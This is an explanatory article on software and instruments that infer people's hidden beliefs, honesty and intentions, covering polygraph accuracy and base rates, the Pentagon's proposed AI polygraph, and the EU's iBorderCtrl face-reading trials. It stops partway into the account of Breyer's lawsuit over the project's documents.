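# Machine inference of people's hidden beliefs, honesty and intentions

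## What is inferred, from what, and how errors are counted

An inference system is software that estimates a person's hidden states (beliefs, feelings, intentions or knowledge they have kept private) from their words, body signals or behaviour. Employers use such systems to score interviews, governments use them to look for opinions in visa holders' posts, and chatbot companies use them to judge whether a user means to hurt someone. The Pentagon is planning an AI-based polygraph.

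Attempts to detect lies with instruments began about a century before today's software. Around 1917, the Harvard researcher William Marston began using blood pressure to look for lies. A few years later John Larson, a police officer with a doctorate in physiology, added pulse and breathing, building the forerunner of today's polygraph. Examiners still run more than 2.5 million polygraph screenings a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). People taking a polygraph know they are being tested because they are strapped to the machine. Oravec (2022), in *The emergence of “truth machines”?*, points out that newer systems can work from webcams, eye trackers and other sensors at a distance, without notice or consent.

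### Four targets

Honesty is the oldest target, and it is easy to confuse with truth. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that the other will believe it. The statement can therefore be a lie even if it is true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, and a perfect lie detector would flag his statement even though it is correct. A sincere witness who remembers wrongly says something false without lying, so checking the facts does not settle whether somebody lied.

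Belief is a wider target, because it covers people who have said nothing false and perhaps nothing at all on the subject. Linguists call opinions, emotions, evaluations and speculations "private states", and *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting political ideology among the tasks that involve inferring such states from ordinary text. Unlike belief, emotion has visible signs, such as a frown, which are easy to mistake for the feeling itself.

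Intention is the hardest of the four to check, because it concerns something that has not happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Such an intention may leave no outward sign. It can also lapse, so an inference can be right even if no act follows.

A measure of one thing is often treated as a measure of another. A polygraph records bodily arousal, the examiner reports dishonesty, and a security agency deciding whom to hire takes the result as a prediction of disloyalty. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of polygraph screening for the US National Academies, found no theory linking, for example, past drug use to the future betrayal of secrets.

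### From signal to decision

Systems that infer beliefs, honesty or intentions work in much the same way. A device or program records a signal, such as a voice, a face or a stream of messages. Software reduces the signal to features, which are numbers that a model can compare across people. The model has learned from labelled examples which features tend to accompany the state being inferred, and it uses them to give the new person a score. The system then compares the score with a threshold to make a decision.

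*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence for written or transcribed statements. The features may be counts of certain kinds of words or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Other systems follow the same sequence with a different signal. EyeDetect, a commercial product, records eye movements during a 30-minute test, and Oravec reports that Uber in Mexico and FedEx in Panama have used it to screen out drivers with criminal histories.

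The meaning of a score depends on the examples the model was trained on, even though the score often looks like a probability. If half the training statements were lies, a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of lying when the model is applied to employees who almost never lie. The model learns whatever separates the examples labelled "lie" from those labelled "truth", which may be something other than dishonesty. In one popular collection of hotel reviews, for example, the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a model can do well by learning where a text came from. Loconte and colleagues found that 74 of the 289 research reports they reviewed had used this collection or its companion.

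### Why the labels are the weak point

Ground truth is independent knowledge of the real hidden state, used to check an estimate. A doctor can check a scan against a biopsy, but there is no comparable test for a belief. Researchers therefore have to set up a study in advance so that they know the hidden state, or settle for a substitute.

The best labels come from laboratory tasks in which the researcher controls the facts, such as a mock crime or a video that participants describe. Only 36 of the 289 reports had labels of that quality. In the largest group, 110 reports, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be truthful and relied on them to comply, although people mix true memories and inventions in both kinds of account. In another 75, researchers inferred the label from a proxy, such as a judge's decision in a trial or a rater's impression that someone was lying. People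 spot lies little better than chance, so a model trained on raters' impressions learns from labels that are often wrong.

Measured accuracy depends partly on these labelling choices. Loconte and colleagues estimate that, compared with verifiable labels, accuracy is 5.7 percentage points higher with labels based on instructions and 5.2 points lower with labels based on plausible proxies such as verdicts. Outsiders also cannot easily check the labels. In *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain 134 collections of true and false statements, but obtained only 49 and standardised 41. In 22 of those 41, the individual statements cannot be verified.

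Researchers studying emotion usually substitute an observer's opinion for the person's actual state. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own state straight afterwards. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is none. The speech model's agreement on how calm or excited the speaker was fell from 0.48 with observers' ratings to 0.03 with the speakers' own. Models working from the transcript fell from above 0.6 to about 0.3 on how negative or positive the speaker felt. Agreement on that second scale rose as high as 0.8 where the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker, but the language model that scored best there had also judged which monologues mattered.

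Results for text are similar. Li and colleagues had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked strangers and five language models to label the same posts. The study scored answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and wrongly named emotions. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28. The language models did better, at 0.40, but that is still a low score.

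A person's own report is also imperfect ground truth. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a study of people working with robots, a model's descriptions of emotion matched observers' accounts better than participants' own (0.86 against 0.69 on a similarity scale). However, participants gave their accounts only after the robot had finished handing things over, and may have tidied up what they felt. Errors in observers' labels still matter more than ordinary noise would, because they can be more common for some groups than for others. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), human annotators read 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, and their majority verdict was wrong for 23.4 per cent of the men's descriptions and 18.2 per cent of the women's. A model that learns from such verdicts is likely to pick up the same gap.

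Errors are harder to count outside the laboratory. The error rate cannot be worked out from case files, because criminals who beat a lie detector almost never tell the police, and innocent suspects sometimes confess after failing one. Agencies may also disagree about what counts as an error. Among the first 2,000 people in a US Energy Department screening programme, 85 reacted strongly and were cleared after admitting minor security lapses. Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was looking for serious breaches, which makes all 85 false positives, meaning people flagged for something they had not done. The examiners seemed to count them as successes. But if the programme is meant to find minor lapses, it missed everyone who had committed one and passed, and the council heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a clearance has committed one.

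### How the polygraph works

A polygraph examiner attaches sensors that record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweat. In the comparison question format, the examiner mixes relevant questions ("Have you committed espionage?") with comparison questions that should make almost anyone uneasy ("Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?"). A guilty person should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent person at least as strongly to the comparison questions. The test is based on the idea that lying causes psychological arousal, which changes the body in ways the sensors can detect. Even if the sensors work perfectly, the conclusion can be wrong, because fear of a false accusation, anger at the examiner or an upsetting memory also causes arousal. The National Research Council concluded that no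 bodily response is unique to deception, and observed that an innocent weapons scientist may well react more strongly to a question about espionage than to one about petty theft. It also cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others already believe guilty, can produce the pattern expected of liars.

Another format avoids part of this difficulty by testing for knowledge. The examiner asks how much money the thief took and reads out five sums, one of them correct. An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most to the correct sum, and a one in 3,125 chance of doing so on five such questions in a row. But the examiner must already know details that only the culprit would recognise, so the method cannot be used to screen a workforce for undiscovered offences.

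### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of people with the hidden state whom a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the state whom it flags anyway. An official looking at a flagged name wants a different number: the chance that this particular person has the state. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have it. It depends on the base rate, the share of all those examined who have the state, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

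positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The National Research Council worked through a hypothetical case of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the 10, then at the accuracy the council assumed, about 16 per cent of loyal employees also fail, which is 1,598 people. Of the 1,606 people who fail, 8 are spies, or about one in 200. Bayes' rule gives the same proportion: (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005.

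A failed test is still evidence, because it multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five (0.80 ÷ 0.16), but those odds start at only 1 to 999. If the same test is given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,800 fail, and 4,000 of those, or five in six, are guilty.

The agency can move the threshold, demanding a stronger reaction before it fails anybody. The council calculated what follows for the 10,000 employees:

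| Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Spies among those who fail | Correct results overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 340 | 1 in 69 | 97% |
| 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 | 99.5% |

The last column shows why "per cent correct" is a poor way to advertise a test. The setting that scores 99.5 per cent misses eight of the ten spies, and passing everyone would score 99.9. If the test is to catch eight spies and half of the people who fail it are to be spies, only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees can fail. That false positive rate is 200 times lower than the one in the example.

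Setting the threshold is a policy choice about which error is worse, although the National Research Council found little awareness of this among the agencies it spoke to. The threshold can also vary between examiners. In a 1981 experiment that the council cites, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts. If they had all used the same nominal threshold, they would have failed between 27 and 76 per cent of the innocent people, depending on the interpreter.

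If anything, the example overstates the polygraph's accuracy. It assumes a score of 0.90 on an accuracy index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection and doesn't depend on the threshold. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, and judged that laboratory studies overstate accuracy in real use. Polygraph practitioners argue the opposite, because volunteers in a mock crime have little to fear, but the council found no compelling theory or clear evidence for that view.

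Screening could still be worth it, even if it means looking into 1,606 people to find eight spies, provided the inquiries are discreet and the spies dangerous. Medicine accepts imperfect screening on similar grounds, but there a positive result usually leads to a better test. The National Research Council knew of no better test to follow a polygraph, and advised agencies that screen to treat a failure as a reason to investigate and never as a basis for personnel action. It also accepted that screening probably deters some wrongdoing and prompts admissions. According to one anecdote it heard, the handlers of John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for the Soviet Union, told him to refuse any promotion that required a polygraph.

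### Harm from error and harm from accuracy

In October 2006 police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus, who worked for a cooking oil company at the port of Newark, of a robbery at knifepoint. He offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence. His mother died in the days before the test, he failed it, and the police refused to let him retake it. The lieutenant who ran the test told the jury that the device was a reliable "truth indicator", and the judge sentenced Mervilus to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury, as MIT Technology Review recounts. This is harm from error, in which a system attributes to a person a state he does not have and he suffers for it. Better accuracy, a fair appeal and a rule against acting on the score alone all reduce this harm.

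Correct inferences can also harm people. An employer who correctly infers that an applicant is depressed, or a government that correctly infers a visitor's politics, has taken away the person's power to decide who knows. Oravec discusses this as mental privacy, the "right and ability to keep private what people think and feel", and connects it to control over how one presents oneself to others. She also notes a legal worry that such a machine makes people testify against themselves. A developer who lowers the error rate reduces the harm from mistakes but makes this loss of privacy worse.

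How much a correct inference wrongs someone depends on what it exposes and to whom. An agency that correctly identifies a spy has done its job, because a spy has no good claim to keep his spying secret. People have a much stronger claim to keep a lawful opinion or a passing mood private. Inferring these can also harm people whom no system ever examines, if they stop saying lawful things for fear of how a program will interpret what they say. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

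A fake lie detector can also get people to reveal secrets because they believe it works. In a 1978 experiment described by the National Research Council, researchers questioned students who had received improper help with a test. Of the 20 students connected to a fake detector, 13 admitted it, compared with 1 of the 20 questioned without the machine.

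## The Pentagon's plan for an AI polygraph

The US Department of Defense wants cameras and machine learning to take over part of the polygraph examiner's work. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, requested $30.3 million over five years in its 2027 budget for a programme called Polygraph Next, or Polygraph+. According to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agency wants $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each of the next four years. Congress had not approved the request as of 25 September 2026.

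The money would pay for "standoff sensing" (taking readings from a body without attaching anything to it), software that scores the readings, and decision aids that help an examiner reach a verdict. DCSA would use these tools to vet staff and for "insider threat detection", the search for people who already have access to secrets and may misuse it. The official name for this work is credibility assessment, which the Department of Defense's *Credibility Assessment (CA) Program* (2015) defines as testing whether a person's statements agree with his or her memories. It therefore assesses whether the person is being honest, not whether the statements are true.

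Today's test requires physical contact with the subject. In *DCSA polygraph, a step closer to a more trusted workforce*, Marcel Bassett (2025) recalls feeling his heartbeat through the cuff on his arm. He was one of more than 30 DCSA employees who volunteered as practice subjects for student examiners. By about 2011, the Defense Department was giving over 43,000 polygraph tests a year, more than double the number a decade earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that most were for screening employees and applicants.

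### How a camera measures pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin briefly darkens, too slightly for the eye to notice. Software can detect this change by averaging the colour of thousands of pixels on the forehead and cheeks in each video frame, which cancels much of the random noise in single pixels. It then discards changes in the average that are too slow or too fast to be a pulse and finds the strongest remaining frequency. If that is 1.2 cycles a second, the heart rate is 72 beats a minute. Breathing is easier to measure because the chest and shoulders visibly rise and fall.

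The colour change is so small on video that a turn of the head or a flickering lamp can obscure it. Talking can too, and is hard to avoid in an interview. Melanin also absorbs light, so the signal tends to be weaker on darker skin. Polygraph examiners compare reactions in the seconds after each question, so a camera that measures average heart rate accurately over a minute may still miss the changes they are looking for.

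Stanciuc describes prototypes that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, commissioned from two firms in 2023. Presage Technologies says it can read a person's pulse and breathing from ordinary camera footage. Altec Research built a device that tracks head movements, facial skin temperature and pore activity, presumably as a substitute for the polygraph's sweat sensors. Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool* lists Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Maryland and Columbia as the universities that were to evaluate the prototypes.

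DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* describes the solicitation the companies were answering. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for sensors that could read breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance, pupil size and eye movements, preferably from a distance. It also wanted software that could score these signals in place of a human, and a real-time display of the results. The new sensors had to be "validated against current [credibility assessment] measures". If that means the polygraph's own readings, a camera could meet the requirement by matching a chest strap's readings, which wouldn't show that either device can detect lies.

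The solicitation also called for the whole system to outperform current methods, which is a harder test. In July 2024 Todd Feathers, a journalist at Gizmodo, filed a public records request, *DIU credibility assessment open solicitation submissions* (2024), for any research results on the two prototypes' accuracy. The Pentagon had probably not published any by then, since he had to request them.

### Text, voices and faces

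The Pentagon considered other signals besides pulse and sweat. As of July 2026, it had been preparing AI tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. Sternstein (2026) reported this in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, citing declassified slides and earlier official statements. Her outlet, Defense News, then asked the Pentagon to respond to criticism of the tools from national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors.

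DCSA replied by email at the end of September that active research and development in its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort includes no generative AI or large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The work also excludes voice analysis, facial action coding (a method of cataloguing facial muscle movements) and the analysis of micro-expressions, which are very brief facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion. The agency said it would keep monitoring these technologies for possible use "down the road".

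This excludes some of the weakest methods. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, dismissed voice stress analysis as useless in a 2008 review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth* repeats the group's joke that a cardboard box wrapped in foil would be cheaper and might work as well, as long as people believed it was a lie detector.

However, the slides also describe models that scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech", and DCSA did not address those. Such a model could count certain kinds of words in a transcript and turn the counts into a score, as many lie-detection programs do, without being a language model or generating anything. "Vocal analyses" would cover the sound of a voice, but perhaps not a transcript of what the person said. The Defense Innovation Unit had also expressed interest in language processing in its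 solicitation. DCSA may have dropped the work on deceptive speech, but it could also be continuing it without contradicting its email.

DCSA's reply also does not exclude some measurements of the face, such as Altec's readings of skin temperature, because these are not facial action coding.

### Consistent scoring and the weak link

The best argument for machine scoring is that human examiners disagree. Federal News Network reports that the way they phrase questions and read charts can affect the result. In the 1981 experiment with six chart interpreters, the strictest would have failed almost three times as many innocent people as the most lenient. Software applies the same rule to every chart. The 2003 National Academies review accepted that computer scoring could reduce bias and remove differences between scorers. It might also help with the backlog of security clearances, which was one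 of the Pentagon's reasons for seeking automation. At least in its general plans for vetting, DCSA (2026) leaves the final decision to humans, promising that "people will own every trust decision".

Ewout Meijer, a psychologist who studies lie detection, told The Intercept (2023) that the problem lies "in the underlying inference" from arousal to lying. A better sensor measures arousal more precisely, but it cannot distinguish a liar's nervousness from that of a truthful person who fears being disbelieved.

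A standard formula from the theory of measurement shows how much better sensors can achieve. If a reading's errors are random, then

correlation of the reading with lying = correlation of arousal with lying × √(reliability of the reading)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences in arousal. If, for illustration, arousal has a correlation of 0.6 with lying and the reading's reliability is 0.8, the reading has a correlation of about 0.54 with lying. Even a perfect instrument would raise that only to 0.60. If a camera is less reliable than a sensor strapped to the body, say 0.6, the correlation drops to 0.46. Contactless sensing may be more comfortable and convenient, but on this reasoning it is a poor way to improve accuracy.

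Warner, who defends these tests, told The Intercept that critics misunderstand correlation. Warner argued that if bodily changes had no correlation with lying, no test could tell liars from truthful people. That is correct, and JASON agreed that the polygraph does much better than chance when the questions concern a specific incident. But JASON judged it not useful for screening, where examiners have no such incident to ask about and very few of the people they test are spies.

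A more promising reply is that machine learning might find signs of deception other than arousal. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for models that could discover new measures of credibility, and a combination of signals might carry information that no single signal does. Nobody can rule this out, but the model would still need training examples in which somebody knows who lied, and those are scarce. JASON found in 2008 that radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of heart rate were mostly unproven for detecting deception and that none was mature.

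The Pentagon has since gathered its own evidence on eye tracking. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces this work through budget documents. DCSA's National Center for Credibility Assessment, which trains federal polygraph examiners, began with EyeDetect, the commercial eye-movement test. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing it on staff in specialised training, with mixed results. The centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a government-owned decision algorithm, and Congress added $3 million for the research in fiscal 2023. Field trials followed with the University of Maryland and Texas A&M University. DCSA says it is evaluating the technology with "rigorous, scientific practices" and will pass the results to decision makers.

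The mixed results on eye tracking are weak support for a larger programme built on similar sensors, though they don't prove that eye tracking fails. According to Stanciuc, experts told MIT Technology Review that AI adds uncertainty to an already weak test. A second human scorer can also catch the first one's error, because the two may make different mistakes, whereas the same program will score the same chart the same way every time.

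### The leak inquiries

DCSA made its request while the Pentagon was using polygraphs to look for people who had talked to journalists. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the officers and civilians who support the country's most senior military commanders, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). That was around 3 per cent of the staff, which numbers between 1,500 and 2,000 according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the highest-ranking US military officials took tests in an inquiry into leaks about weapons stockpiles.

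Salon (2025), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon began an earlier round of polygraph tests on senior officers and political staff in 2025, then stopped after an adviser, Patrick Weaver, complained to the White House that investigators had targeted him unfairly. That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on a draft policy, not yet approved, for random polygraphs of people with access to classified information on the Joint Staff and in the defence secretary's office.

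Random testing would matter because the Pentagon's rules treat screening differently from investigation. The Department of Defense's *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010), amended in 2020, allows leak investigators to test someone only after they have interviewed that person, formed a reasonable belief that he or she was involved or knows something, and taken the investigation as far as circumstances allow by other means. Screening requires no such suspicion, yet its standard questions include whether the person has deliberately given classified material to anyone unauthorised. A random programme could therefore be used to ask people whom nobody suspects the main question in a leak investigation.

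The number of suspects still affects what a failed test means. If one of 50 people was the leaker and the test was as accurate as in the National Research Council's spy example, about eight of the other 49 would also fail.

### What a flagged employee can do

The federal law that restricts lie detectors in private companies exempts the government, so a Pentagon employee depends largely on the department's own rules for protection. Those rules require consent, which must be written for most polygraph tests, and let the person stop at any time. Consent matters more with a camera, which can in principle take readings from someone who has not agreed to a test. The freedom to refuse is limited in practice, because the department may deny access to secret information to anyone who refuses, and many jobs require that access.

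An employee who fails a screening test has several protections. The examiner's verdict becomes official only after a second reviewer has checked the data. If the agency thinks the result raises a significant question about the person's clearance, it must offer another test. If that test doesn't resolve the question, the head of the employee's service or agency may open a counterintelligence investigation. The head may also temporarily suspend the person's access after finding in writing that the risk to national security is unacceptable. The department may not use that suspension as grounds for any adverse personnel action.

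The employee then has 30 days to appeal to the head of the same service or agency, who also has the power to order the suspension. That official's decision on the appeal is final. The rules provide for the retest and this appeal after screening tests, but not after tests in a leak inquiry.

Polygraph Next would have to meet other requirements before it could be used on these employees. Outside approved research, the polygraph is the only instrument the Department of Defense may use to screen Americans. Before the department can add another, the National Center for Credibility Assessment must confirm that independent research and field tests support the new instrument's accuracy, and a senior Pentagon official must then approve it. The centre is part of DCSA, the agency asking for the money. New scoring software might be easier to introduce than new sensors, because examiners have to score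 charts by the methods the centre teaches, and the centre can change what it teaches.

The government-wide directives on security clearances are another obstacle. As of 2025, they did not authorise officials to treat eye-movement data or algorithmic credibility scores as evidence, according to Biometric Update. When the publication asked whether that would change, DCSA referred the question to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues the directives.

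None of these rules protects people from what they say after a bad result. The examiner interviews the person as soon as the charts have been analysed, and the Federation of American Scientists observed that many people faced with a "significant response" volunteer damaging facts about themselves. After taking legal advice, agencies refer admissions of unreported crimes to investigators. A false positive can therefore lead an innocent person to reveal a secret unrelated to spying or leaks.

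## Face reading by border guards and police in the EU and China

The European Union has tried reading facial expressions at its borders. From September 2016 to August 2019, it paid €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project meant to speed up checks on non-EU citizens at land crossings and identify those who were lying. A consortium of 13 partners, including universities, technology firms and security agencies, ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

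The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Before leaving home, travellers logged on, uploaded an image of their passport and answered questions from a border guard avatar while a webcam filmed their faces. They then received a QR code to show at the crossing. When a guard scanned it, a tablet displayed a score out of 100. If the system judged enough answers false, it put the traveller in a medium-risk or high-risk group, usually without telling them the result.

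The practical case for the project was that a machine could do the first interview before travellers reached the border, so that guards could spend their time on those most likely to be hiding something. Guards already have to judge honesty in interviews of a few minutes, and people are poor at spotting lies. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* that human observers also tire and disagree with one another.

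### How Silent Talker scored a face

The lie-detecting component, Silent Talker, came from Manchester Metropolitan University. Janet Rothwell, who trained the first version in the early 2000s, had lived next door to a student murdered by the serial killer Peter Sutcliffe, known as the Yorkshire Ripper. Police had interviewed and released Sutcliffe nine times, and Rothwell told MIT Technology Review that she had wondered whether a computer could have flagged something in his behaviour.

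The version built for iBorderCtrl used a chain of neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. The first networks found the head and eyes in each frame of video. Others classified the state of these features, such as whether the left eye was closed or half closed. The software then summarised how these states changed over one second (30 frames) as 38 numbers called channels, most of which described the eyes, the face or the angle of the head. A final network turned the channels into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

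Each answer lasted several seconds, so the software averaged:

score for an answer = sum of the scores for each usable second ÷ number of usable seconds

The software used only the seconds in which it could detect the face and both eyes. An average score of +0.05 or more counted as deceptive, −0.05 or less as truthful, and anything in between as "unknown". For example, three seconds scored at −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4 average +0.1, so the answer would count as deceptive. The "unknown" band covers only a twentieth of the scale, so the system would label most weak signals as firmly as strong ones.

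O'Shea and colleagues call the movements they measure microgestures. Unlike a micro-expression, a microgesture can be as slight as an eyelid dropping halfway, and the developers assign it no meaning in advance. They accept the psychologists' criticism that no single movement reveals a lie, and rely on the network to find combinations that do. "We don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one," Jim O'Shea told MIT Technology Review. But their paper does contain a theory, which assumes that liars behave differently because of stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone. An honest traveller answering an official in a foreign language may well show the first three.

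### The suitcase experiment

To train and test the system, O'Shea and colleagues recruited 32 people and had 17 of them lie. The 15 truth-tellers kept their own identities and packed a suitcase with harmless holiday items. The liars received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative in the EU. They packed the same items, but an accomplice of the researchers hid something forbidden in a perfume box. The hidden item was a test tube representing a biological hazard, soap powder representing drugs, or seeds, depending on the group. Some of those with the test tube also watched a video about turning diseases into weapons, meant to raise the emotional stakes.

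Everyone then answered the same 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher pressed the button for each question.

The paper reports two tests. In the first, the researchers pooled 86,586 one-second slices of video and held some back for testing. The best network classified about 97 per cent of those correctly, but the training data included other slices of the same people, so the network could succeed by recognising individuals. In the second test, the researchers trained on 30 people and tested on the other two, one liar and one truth-teller. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs, and average accuracy fell to 73.66 per cent for liars and 75.55 per cent for truth-tellers.

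Only the second test resembles a border, where the system has never seen the traveller before. Accuracy in that test varied widely between people, from 100 per cent for five of the nine liars to only 10 per cent for another. If the two results in each run are averaged and the nine runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 61 to 89 per cent. The system probably did better than guessing in this experiment, but nine runs are too few to show by how much. The real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the runs drew on the same 32 people and so are not independent.

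### Why the result does not carry over to travellers

The two groups also differed in gender, and the network could have learned that difference. Seven of the ten women in the experiment were liars, compared with 10 of the 22 men. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2020) reports that gender was one of the network's 38 inputs. Someone who called every woman a liar and every man honest would have been right about 19 of the 32 people, or 59 per cent, without looking at any facial movements.

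The results for individuals suggest that the network may have learned something like this:

| Person tested | Number of runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lying woman | 5 | 87% |
| Lying man | 4 | 57% |
| Truthful man | 8 | 80% |
| Truthful woman | 1 | 38% |

These averages, calculated from the developers' figures, rest on too few people to prove a bias, but they are what one would expect from a system that leans towards calling women liars. The 32 people included ten whom the paper describes as "Asian/Arabic" and no black participants. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance of gender and ethnicity might have affected performance, and say a larger and more varied group would help. MIT Technology Review later reported that the software had separate settings for men and women, but that O'Shea was not certain whether it needed any for ethnic background or age.

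The liars also had to remember an invented biography, so the network may have detected the effort of recalling it. A real smuggler travelling under his own name would answer most of the questions truthfully and easily. The experiment included no truthful people who had something to lose if they were disbelieved, so it could not measure how often the system mistakes such people's fear for deceit.

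Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add a statistical reason for doubt. Slices of one person's face closely resemble each other, so the 86,586 slices are less informative than the same number of independent samples. In effect, the network had 30 people from whom to learn a pattern across 38 channels, so it could easily fit the quirks of those individuals. The two researchers calculate that even at the published accuracy, if 5 per cent of travellers lied, only about 14 per cent of the people flagged would be lying. Among 1,000 travellers, the system would flag about 232 honest people and miss about 13 of the 50 liars. Guards could question the honest people again and release them, so each error might cause only a delay, but every such interview would reduce the promised time saving.

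Earlier versions had similar problems. O'Shea and colleagues report accuracy of 74 to 87 per cent in the first experiments, but MIT Technology Review writes that the system never passed 80 per cent while Rothwell was working on it. Rothwell recalled that it failed altogether when people wore glasses. The company that now sells Silent Talker told the magazine that its experiments have had hundreds of participants in total, but that some of the experiments are commercial and confidential.

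In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tested the system by answering its questions honestly before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. The software classified 4 of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman said the result meant she should face further checks, though he and his colleagues did not carry them out. She obtained the result only by filing a request under European privacy law. One false alarm is weak evidence about the system's overall accuracy, but her result is consistent with the laboratory figure, which suggests that the system misjudges 24 per cent of truthful answers, or about four in 16.

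The border trials could have produced better numbers than either the laboratory or a single reporter, but apparently they did not. Patrick Breyer, the politician who later sued over the project, writes in *iBorderCtrl* that the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted in answer to parliamentary questions that nobody had evaluated what share of participants the system classified as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups.

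### Do faces reveal feelings?

Silent Talker can work only if lying produces certain mental states and those states show in the face. Psychologists have argued about the second condition for decades. The best-known review of the evidence is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists who started with differing views. They asked whether people reliably make a given face when they feel a given emotion, whether that face is specific to that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

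They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not often enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. By Barrett's summary of the data, angry people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A program that detects every scowl would therefore miss most anger and report anger in some people who are not angry.

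The review covers emotions, not lies, so it doesn't directly refute Silent Talker. Silent Talker's developers told MIT Technology Review that criticism of this sort was "not relevant", because their software does not look for standard expressions. They may be right that a combination of 38 measurements holds information that a scowl does not. But if the link between a feeling and a face changes with the person and the situation, as the review suggests, there is little reason to expect a pattern learned from 30 volunteers in Manchester to hold for a lorry driver at the Serbian border. On deception itself, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite a 2003 analysis of 158 possible cues to lying, which found most of them unreliable.

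The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), in which Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tend to accompany particular settings, such as weddings or sports events, in much the same way around the world. A program can therefore learn something from faces about what is going on. However, the study did not ask the people in the videos what they felt, and it found patterns across many people, while a border guard needs to know about one person.

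The 2026 podcast study by El-Tawil and colleagues found a gap between observers' ratings and people's own, but it used voices rather than faces, so it supports Barrett's argument only by analogy.

### Breyer v Research Executive Agency

Checking iBorderCtrl independently required its documents. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, requested them under the EU's freedom of information law. The Research Executive Agency, which manages EU research grants, released a few and withheld most, saying disclosure would harm the consortium's commercial interests. Breyer sued the agency in March 2019.

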